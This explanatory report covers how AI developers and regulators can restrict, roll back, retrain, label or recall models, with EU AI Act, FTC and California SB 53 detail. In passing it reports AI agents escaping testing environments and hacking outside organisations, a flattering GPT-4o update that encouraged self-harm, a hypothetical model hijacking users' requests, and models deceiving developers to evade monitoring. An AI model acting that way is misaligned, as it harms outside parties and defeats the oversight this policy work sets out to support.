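Blocking accounts makes sense when a few identifiable people cause the harm, as in a covert influence operation. Other users lose almost nothing if the developer picks the right accounts, but doing so is hard. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users run propaganda accounts. A detector that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the other users would flag about 10,000 innocent people, at least ten for every propagandist it caught. Staff therefore have to investigate before banning anyone.

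Blocking whole countries is easier to get round. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but according to Bot Mutiny, the Russians behind the fake research centre in Latin America used VPNs, which hide a user's location. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the promoters of the "International Burke Institute" also used VPNs.

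An allowlist takes the opposite approach and admits only approved users. It is much more restrictive, because everyone else loses access until they prove who they are. O'Brien and colleagues would use it mainly in emergencies, to keep a model running for customers such as emergency services while cutting off the public.

A developer can also cap the number of requests a user may send, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest as a way to slow the production of misinformation. But the cap may hinder legitimate users more than the people it targets. An operator who wants 10,000 short comments a day, and can get 20 from each request, needs only 500 requests. If each account were limited to 100 requests a day, the operator would need only five accounts, while a programmer who uses the model all day might reach the limit by midday.

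The number of posts these operations can generate may not be their main limit, since their reach depends mostly on which accounts post the material. In one batch of AI-written posts from a Russian network, some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). With only half as many posts, the operators could still have given the ones they had to the popular accounts.

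### Limits on features and uses

Restricting a feature works best when the harm comes from one part of what a model does. If a chatbot invents voter registration deadlines, the developer can replace its answers about voting with a link to the official website, and people can keep using it for everything else. Other options include filtering outputs, resetting a conversation after a set number of messages and stopping a model from taking actions without approval. Resets might be appropriate if very long conversations with a companion chatbot are found to make people lonelier, though they would also interrupt someone editing a novel. Developers can also reduce how much text a model can process at once, but this breaks any application whose requests exceed the new limit.

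Determined users can often get past such protections. According to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers bypassed safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have had roughly a 7% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 97%. A filter is therefore more useful if the developer also suspends accounts that keep trying to bypass it.

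Filters work poorly against persuasion because a covert campaign's argument can't be told apart from a student's essay on the same subject by its text. A usage rule can cover who is writing and why, so the developer can permit the essay but forbid using the model to run the campaign's fake accounts. The developer can also forbid high-stakes uses, such as rejecting job applicants without human review, or offer customers a narrower model that does only one task.

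Rules alone don't stop people who intend to break them. OpenAI prohibits fraud, yet it found a network, probably in Cambodia, that was using its models to run romance scams and was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The rule was useful mainly because it let OpenAI ban the accounts once it found them. Rules are also hard to enforce when another company builds the model into its own product, because the model's developer may not know who the users are.

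### Shutdown, earlier versions and retraining

Shutdown can be permanent or last until an independent review approves the model's return. It makes sense when the harm affects most of a model's uses, or when the developer doesn't understand the cause and the danger is too great to wait. Every legitimate user loses access. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica after three days, but as O'Brien and colleagues note, neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it.

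If a harm began with an update, returning to the previous version may remove it with much less disruption than withdrawing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI did this in 2025 after outside testers found that an April update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Users lose the update's improvements, and the older version may have faults that the update fixed. Developers should keep the old version ready to run, or they may be unable to return to it when they need to.

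Retraining takes longer but can correct a fault that every version has. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or try to make it forget what it has learned. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that a small amount of further training may reverse such "unlearning". Removing knowledge can also make a model worse at legitimate work, since the same biology can help people modify pathogens or develop vaccines. Persuasion poses the same difficulty, because the skills that make propaganda convincing are also used in charity appeals. Training a chatbot to check its facts is more promising, because hardly anyone benefits from its errors.

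### Labels on AI-made content

A label tells people where content came from and leaves it available, so it burdens legitimate users less than most restrictions do. Its effect depends on how people use that information, and they seem to use it very little when they read arguments.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could have reduced the effect slightly, but probably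 by less than a fifth. Nearly 95% of the participants who saw the AI label believed it, so the result isn't due to people ignoring the label. The researchers chose issues on which few people hold firm views and corrected any factual errors in the messages, so the experiment doesn't show how labels affect false claims.

Labels have more effect when applied to pictures, where the source bears directly on whether the event happened. For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. "AI-generated" or "Misleading" labels reduced people's belief that the pictured events had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. But when only some posts in a feed carried labels, people became slightly more inclined to believe the unlabeled ones, an increase about a fifth the size of that reduction.

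This side effect matters because platforms miss much of what they should label. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers also uploaded material from ten popular AI tools with its standard hidden markings intact, and the platforms labelled 61% of it.

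The two studies together give a rough estimate of the effect of partial labelling. If a third of fake images carry labels, the labels reduce average belief in fake images by 0.33 × 0.27, or 0.09 standard deviations. Increased belief in the unlabelled two-thirds offsets about 0.67 × 0.054, or 0.04, of that. The net reduction is about 0.05, less than a fifth of what labelling every fake image would achieve. The increase in belief in unlabelled images probably depends on how many labels people see, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

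Labels can also make people doubt true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling an AI-made image reduced belief in the accompanying post even when its claim was true. If a charity labelled an AI image in an accurate appeal, people would believe the appeal less. The press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that labels on science posts lowered the credibility of true claims and raised that of false ones.

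Warnings on the chatbot itself have similar limits. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three notices on a flattering chatbot with 2,610 people. A plain statement that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect on how people saw it. Explicit warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in it but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

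### One propaganda campaign

The whole list can be applied to a case in OpenAI's February 2026 report. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers.

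OpenAI banned the account, which was the obvious response and harmed no one else. But the ban also ended the status reports, which were the best evidence of what the group was doing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes delay acting against an attacker to learn who it is and what it wants. Delaying the ban would be reasonable here while the model was only tidying up office documents, but not if it was writing the propaganda.

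The other measures would have achieved less. Editing a periodic report takes few requests, so a cap on requests would have made no difference. Training had already led the model to refuse to plan the campaign, and a filter strict enough to block the editing would also block ordinary civil servants' reports. OpenAI's rules already prohibited covert influence operations. No new version had caused the problem, so returning to an old one would not solve it. Operators who hide behind thousands of fake accounts would not keep a label on their posts. Shutting ChatGPT down would have taken it away from hundreds of millions of people, while the one person responsible could have switched to another model.

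The most useful further step was to act outside the model, against the fake accounts the campaign needed to reach anyone. Social networks can remove those accounts no matter who or what wrote the posts. A developer can help by giving the networks account names, sample texts and other traces from its investigation.

### One fall in hiring

Suppose an experiment finds that accountancy firms given a bookkeeping assistant hire four trainees a year, while similar firms without it hire five. The assistant works accurately, and nobody is breaking a rule.

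| Measure | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Block some firms | They buy a rival's assistant |
| Cap requests | Firms need more staff at busy times, but shopkeepers who can't afford an accountant also lose help |
| Require a person to approve each step | More work for people, but much of the saving in time disappears |
| Forbid use that replaces staff | The developer receives invoices, not hiring plans, so it can't enforce the rule |
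| Return to an earlier version | Some junior work comes back until firms switch to another product |
| Retrain the model to do bookkeeping badly | Customers get wrong accounts |
| Label accounts prepared with AI | Clients who prefer human work can pay for it, if there are any |
| Shut the model down | Every user loses it, and most firms replace it |

Requiring approval has the most evidence behind it, because the American payroll study linked young workers' losses to automated use of Claude but not to collaborative use. But people may work alongside a model because it can't do their jobs alone, in which case making accountants work that way wouldn't protect anyone. A firm could also have one senior bookkeeper approve everything and still hire only four trainees.

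Labeling AI-written text does little to help copywriters, the other running example. If knowing that AI wrote an argument barely changes how persuasive people find it, advertisers have little reason to pay more for a human author.

Nearly all of these measures try to make the product less useful, because its usefulness reduces hiring. Governments have better tools, except where a fault in the model causes the losses.

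### Help for displaced workers

Advance notice of layoffs is the simplest safeguard for workers. US federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff or the closure of a site. This lets people look for work while still earning and gives local job centres time to prepare. It doesn't help trainees whom the firm would otherwise have hired.

How much retraining helps depends heavily on the programme. In a large randomised evaluation of American job centres for the Department of Labor, published in 2017, the research firm Mathematica found that one-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but that offering money for training as well had no detectable further benefit within 30 months. Programmes that select applicants carefully and train them for particular industries have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth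 and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials in which such programmes raised earnings by more than 10%. Most of those trainees had been in low-paid work, so a laid-off accountant might gain less. Organisers also have to guess which occupations will still be hiring when the course ends.

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. An American scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign competition covered half of the drop in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 a year to $36,000 would have received $6,000 a year until reaching the maximum in the second year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the paper estimates that the scheme paid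 for itself. This is encouraging evidence for experienced workers whom AI displaces, but not for new graduates, who have no previous wage to insure.

Taxes can affect a firm's decision to automate. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the US taxed labour at more than 25%, and software and equipment at about 5% after the tax changes of 2017. Narrowing the gap would make labour cheaper relative to machines. The evidence that this would raise employment comes mostly from economic models. A tax on AI would also fall on uses that displace nobody.

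A tax cut for hiring young people addresses the problem in the example more directly. Sweden sharply reduced the payroll tax that employers paid on young workers, and their employment rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, according to Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*. Such subsidies are expensive because governments also pay for people whom firms would have hired anyway. If 2,000 firms received $5,000 for every trainee, and each went back from four trainees to five, the government would spend $50 million to create 2,000 posts, or $25,000 for each additional trainee. The subsidy may still be worthwhile if the trainees would otherwise miss the start of a career, and the government could reduce the cost by paying only for hires above a firm's recent average.

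### Preparing for a measure and watching for trouble

O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Wrong answers about voting are a good example because a developer can measure them quickly and has a safeguard that works within hours.

The developer decides in advance what would trigger a response. Suppose it checks 1,000 answers about voting each week and has agreed to act if more than 2% could mislead a voter. If the true rate is 2%, the weekly figure will usually fall between 1.1% and 2.9% by chance. The developer could therefore investigate above 2% and switch to official links automatically above 3%. The lower trigger helps it respond to a real problem sooner, and the automatic switch avoids a delay in which managers might still be discussing the figures when voter registration closes.

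Somebody also needs the authority to act. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a model starts to hijack other users' requests at one in the morning. An automatic limit suspends access for most customers. The head of the security team then shuts the model down completely without waking the chief executive, as the company's plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues also describe Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line trigger a pause. A developer could similarly let the staff who check election answers pause that feature alone. A board has time to deliberate about slow effects, such as a fall in hiring.

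The developer's contracts should reserve its right to restrict or remove a model. A guarantee of 99.9% availability, with no exception for safety, allows less than nine hours of interruption a year and could pressure the developer to restore a dangerous model. Customers also need a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or trained staff. O'Brien and colleagues caution that in some critical uses it may be safer to rely less on AI from the start than to depend on a backup.

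Monitoring combines the developer's own tests with user complaints, outside researchers' findings and news reports. Staff have to sort real problems from false alarms and harmless events, such as an auditor testing the system. Staff will start to ignore alarms if too many are false, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend low thresholds for mild responses and much higher ones for shutdown. Monitoring effects on jobs and political opinion also requires outside surveys and payroll data.

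### Carrying it out and deciding when to stop

The developer should first contain the harm, then fix its cause. For the voting errors, it would replace the model's answers with official links, then perhaps retrain the model or change which websites it searches. O'Brien and colleagues recommend immediately telling relevant government agencies and other developers whose models might have the same fault. Customers whose work involves safety should be told next, before the public, so that they have time to switch to their fallback. In this case, election officials should be among the first to be told, since they can publicly correct the false deadline.

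A withdrawn feature or model should come back only when it meets set conditions. The developer could require that fewer than 1% of answers be misleading for four consecutive weeks, and that an outside auditor repeat the test on questions the developer hasn't seen. Medical trials have stricter conditions for restarting. When a volunteer in a COVID-19 vaccine trial fell ill, the company could pause the trial while an independent safety board investigated and recommended whether to restart. Regulators then reviewed the recommendation, and AstraZeneca needed approval in several countries to continue one of its trials.

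The developer should also check whether the harm fell, not only whether the measure worked as designed. Replacing wrong deadlines with links will bring the error rate close to zero, but some voters won't open the link. The next day, the developer could ask a sample of users when registration closes and compare their answers with those from a sample surveyed before the change. To improve the safeguard without exposing anyone to the old errors, it could randomly give some users only a link and others a link with the deadline copied from the official site.

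The reach of an influence operation's posts before and after a ban is a better measure of harm than the number of banned accounts, which measures the developer's effort. Only the social networks have the figures on reach. A government that subsidises trainees needs to compare hiring at firms that qualify with hiring at similar firms that don't. In each case, somebody has to collect the first set of figures before the measure begins.

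### Why developers hesitate

A company that restricts a popular model loses revenue immediately, while the benefit may go to people who were never its customers. Some users will move to a competitor and stay there. Business customers may demand refunds or blame the developer when their own products fail. These problems grow as more companies build on a model, so a developer may find it hardest to restrict a model when it affects the most people.

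A company acting alone can also achieve little when operators use several companies' models. OpenAI disrupted one group that Anthropic had recently reported, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). If two companies can recognise the same operator, they can block it at about the same time, and neither loses a customer worth keeping. Cooperation is much harder when the measure would make every company lose legitimate business.

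O'Brien and colleagues suggest several ways to make a costly decision easier. Companies could commit publicly to their triggers in advance, and regulators could penalise those that ignored them. Developers could also form mutual insurance clubs, as shipowners do, to share the losses of any member that had to withdraw a model. A club would need strict rules, or a careless developer could leave the others to pay for its mistakes.

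### What can be done about a downloaded model

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had more than 3 million downloads a month from one site, according to Casper and colleagues. Users can remove a downloaded model's filters, ignore its usage rules and train away its refusals. People have already modified thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards.

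The best opportunities for safeguards therefore come before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing malicious retraining than defences added later. Casper and colleagues found better evidence for using filtering to remove an entire technical field than to change a general tendency such as toxicity. This makes it more suitable for dangerous biology than for propaganda, since a model could hardly learn to write well without learning to persuade.

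Developers can also release a model in stages and stop if something goes wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested it first, then the developer offered it as a hosted service, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During the hosted stage, a developer can observe real users and still withdraw the model. A few weeks would be enough to find many wrong answers, but not to detect a change in graduate recruitment.

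After release, other companies have more control over a model than its developer does. Hosting sites, for example, can take its files down. Researchers can sometimes trace a modified copy to the original model and so learn whose safeguards failed. Cloud companies rent out the computers on which most large-scale services run, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies check the identity of their biggest customers and shut down harmful uses. This could affect the largest models most, because running them takes more computing power than most people have at home, but it wouldn't stop someone from running a small model on a laptop.

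Labels are unreliable here as well, because users can switch them off. Social networks can still remove fake accounts, and election offices can still correct false deadlines, without knowing which model wrote the text. Propagandists have no reason to install a corrected version, unlike most businesses, which don't want to give customers wrong answers.

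## What regulators can legally require

Developers can take any of these measures voluntarily, but a regulator needs legal power to compel one that refuses. The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit such power. Under the Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for not complying. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and supervises the models through its AI Office. American regulators mostly have to rely on laws about consumer protection and catastrophic accidents.

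### What the EU counts as a systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can qualify because its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate other models with an equivalent impact. Another Commission Q&A page lists the number of users among the criteria, so a chatbot of fairly ordinary ability might qualify because hundreds of millions of people use it.

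The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, from the model to the products and businesses that use it.

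The European Commission can act on foreseeable harm, so it doesn't have to wait until a model has changed an election. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act gives examples of systemic risks, including negative effects on democratic processes and economic security, the spread of false content, and disinformation that threatens democratic values. It doesn't mention jobs, but that doesn't settle whether job loss can count as a systemic risk, because recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it but don't create duties.

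### What developers have to do

Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may arise from a model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay, and keep the model secure against theft and attack. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. The risks it requires them to address include harmful manipulation but not job loss.

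The duty to report serious incidents is poorly suited to social effects. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, this definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

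If a chatbot sent 2,000 voters to the wrong polling station, only the fundamental rights category might fit. Someone would have to identify the obligation and show who breached it, and a chatbot's wrong answer may not breach any. A fall in trainee hiring fits none of the categories, since the model worked properly and damaged no property. The relevant duty for both effects is to assess and reduce systemic risks, because that duty doesn't depend on a particular event.

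### From a request for information to a recall

Four articles of the AI Act set out the European Commission's powers: *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluation, *Article 93* on measures and *Article 101* on fines. Before using any of the first three, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Commission calls informal technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves the formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough.

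Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It could ask, for example, how a company tested its chatbot's answers about elections. The request must include a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the developer hasn't provided enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access it can demand, which may include the model's weights, the computers that host it and everything the developer's own employees can see. Hardly any outside researcher gets this much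 access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission make three kinds of request to a model's developer. It can request that the developer comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It can request measures to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

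Article 93 is oddly drafted in two ways. It lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a developer never assessed its model's effect on elections, the Commission could fine it for infringing Article 55, or evaluate the model and then require mitigation. Article 93 also requires an evaluation before the Commission can request mitigation, but not before it can request a recall. Under the text, a recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate", a test that also applies to requests for compliance and mitigation. EU law also requires official action to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a new filter.

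The meaning of "recall" is also uncertain, because the Act defines it for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, while Article 93 applies to models, such as the one inside the chatbot. Recalling a system means having it returned, taken out of service or disabled once organisations have it. Withdrawing a system means keeping it off the market while it is still in the supply chain. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which shows the Act as amended in 2026, still defines recall for AI systems.

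The distinction matters little in practice for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't take back or disable the systems that other companies have built on it. Article 93 requests go to the model's developer, so they wouldn't bind a cloud company that only hosts copies.

During a structured dialogue, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies offer to change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

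Under Article 93, the Commission can only "request" measures, but a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a company with a turnover of €100 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. A large company might therefore earn more by keeping a popular model on sale than it would lose from one fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

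Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. That is too slow if a chatbot is giving voters the wrong deadline two weeks before an election. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has infringed the Act. The Commission would need to point to a breached duty, such as a failure to assess the risk of wrong answers, and not just to a wrong answer.

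### Two findings under the EU rules

Suppose a new version of a popular chatbot is more persuasive and less accurate than the last one, as happened with GPT-4o, and an EU country is about to vote. Suppose also that an experiment confirms that a bookkeeping assistant leads accountancy firms to hire fewer trainees. The legal tests apply differently to these two findings.

| Test | Persuasive, inaccurate chatbot | Bookkeeping assistant |
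|---|---|---|
| Risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities | Arguable, since weaker models also persuade people | Arguable, since older software also replaced junior work |
| Significant impact on the EU market through reach or harm | Recital 110 mentions democratic processes, but the size of the effect is uncertain | Harm to "society as a whole" could include it, but no text mentions jobs |
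| Can spread at scale | Yes, through the chatbot and products built on it | Yes, through accounting products built on the model |
| An evaluation of the model raises serious concern | Experiments can measure persuasion and accuracy | Tests can show what work the model does, but not whom firms hire |

The chatbot's developer would probably contest the first test. It could argue that much of the persuasive effect doesn't depend on using the most persuasive model, since the average model in the largest persuasion experiment was about four-fifths as persuasive as the newer GPT-4o. The Commission could reply that AI had beaten champion debaters by 2026 and that, as Recital 110 states, the risk grows with capability. Wrong voting deadlines are harder to fit into the definition because they result from a model's unreliability, not from an advanced ability. The recital does mention reliability as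 an influence on systemic risk, so the Commission would have an argument, but it wouldn't be certain to win.

Both sides would also argue about the size of the effect. The Commission could cite Lin and colleagues' experiment around Poland's presidential election, which was at least conducted in the EU. The developer could answer that experimental effects may shrink to almost nothing across an electorate. Since the law covers foreseeable effects, the Commission would not have to prove that any votes changed, but it would have to show that a significant impact was more than a theoretical possibility.

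The Commission could resolve much of this by requesting the developer's own comparison of the two versions and then having experts test both on randomly chosen volunteers. If the results confirmed the finding, the developer could offer to retrain the model and refer voting questions to official websites, and the Commission could make those promises binding. This seems much more likely than withdrawal. A court might well find withdrawal unnecessary, because returning to the old version would remove the extra effect with far less burden.

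Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is more useful against a covert influence operation. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to identify and reduce risks to elections. *Recital 120* of the AI Act, reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links the rules on labelling AI-made content to that duty. The Commission can therefore put pressure on the social networks that host the fake accounts, whichever model generated the posts. The maximum fine is also higher, at 6% of turnover, according to Christoph.

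The bookkeeping case is harder to prove with the AI Act's powers. The Commission can demand information and access from the developer, but these articles don't let it demand payroll records from accountancy firms, so it would have to rely on official statistics or on researchers who had persuaded employers to cooperate. The strongest evidence of a decline among young workers is American. A developer would certainly cite the Danish study, which comes from inside the EU and found no effect on earnings or hours, though the Commission could answer that its data end in 2024.

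Even with convincing evidence, the Commission would have to explain why acting against one model was appropriate when firms could switch to another. It could partly avoid this problem by making the same request to every developer with a similar product. But Article 93 applies only to developers, so the Commission can't use it to make a government subsidise trainees. The Commission could more realistically use the Act to ask developers whether they had considered job loss as a risk to society, and to request their usage figures by industry and region.

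Software that screens job applicants falls under a separate part of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. The EU can also ban a use outright, as it did with AI "nudification" apps in December 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

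On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from testing environments and hacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Cornelißen thought the Commission had not publicly raised recall in connection with specific incidents before.

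Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating the two companies over these incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered subjects including security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Such monitoring could eventually produce evidence about social effects, although the Commission was asking about it because of hacking.

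Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg, however, that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

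The AI Office may not have enough staff to pursue slower harms as well. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request in August. Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests that results will also take time. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, and later opened others against TikTok and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

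### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on an incident that happens during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel says there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to these models. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

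The Commission believes that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Article 55 partly supports this, because the duty to assess risks includes risks arising from development. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a model can count as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal use doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. But an agent undergoing a test may not be part of a system in service, so the argument doesn't clearly cover the summer's incidents, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

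The dispute makes little difference to effects on elections and jobs, since a model has to be in public use to cause them. A more relevant difficulty, which Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised with Soares, is that a company under investigation can answer that it has shut down the model in question and now uses another. If the Commission spent a year proving that one version misled voters, the developer might have replaced it several times by then. A binding commitment that covers later versions would be more useful than recalling an old one.

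The Commission also depends on developers to report their own problems. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May. That incident was a discrete event involving another organisation's computers, and a company would overlook a small change in its users' beliefs much more easily.

### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator, has no law written for AI models, so it relies on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. The unfairness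 test resembles the decision rule for weighing harms against the downsides of acting, though Congress wrote the test with ordinary products in mind.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The FTC demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that it said it had done the same with people at other AI companies. If the FTC finds a violation, it can order a company to stop the practice or negotiate a settlement that changes the product. Some of its past settlements required companies to delete models trained on improperly obtained data.

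The FTC could bring a deception case against a company that advertised its chatbot as a reliable guide to voting while knowing that a third of its answers were wrong or outdated. The FTC would need evidence of the advertising and the error rate, but it would not have to show how many votes were lost. If the company made no such promise and told users to check with election officials, the FTC would have to argue unfairness. The company could then reply that voters could reasonably have avoided the injury by checking. Persuasion by an openly partisan chatbot would be even harder to challenge, because the US Constitution strongly protects political speech.

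The test works badly for displaced workers because it concerns injury to consumers. A copywriter who loses a client to a chatbot isn't a customer of the company that sells it, and the client benefits from the lower price. The FTC could act against a company that lied to employers about what its product could do, but that wouldn't protect workers from a product that worked as advertised.

The federal government can sometimes act faster with laws that have little to do with consumers. In June 2026 it used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

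### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the term covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
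- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Developers must report an incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unlike the EU's definition of a serious incident, the fourth category can apply before anyone suffers harm.

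None of the categories covers diffuse social harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in one of several listed ways, such as help with making a biological weapon. Wages that workers lose because of a chatbot would not count, however large the total, because they are not property damage and do not result from a single incident. A false story that decided an election would not count either unless it led to something like mass violence, and the developer could still dispute whether the violence arose in a listed way.

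SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report incidents. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't give anyone the power to recall a model. A company that promised to test for election interference and didn't could therefore be penalized for breaking that promise, even though the law doesn't count election interference as a catastrophic risk.

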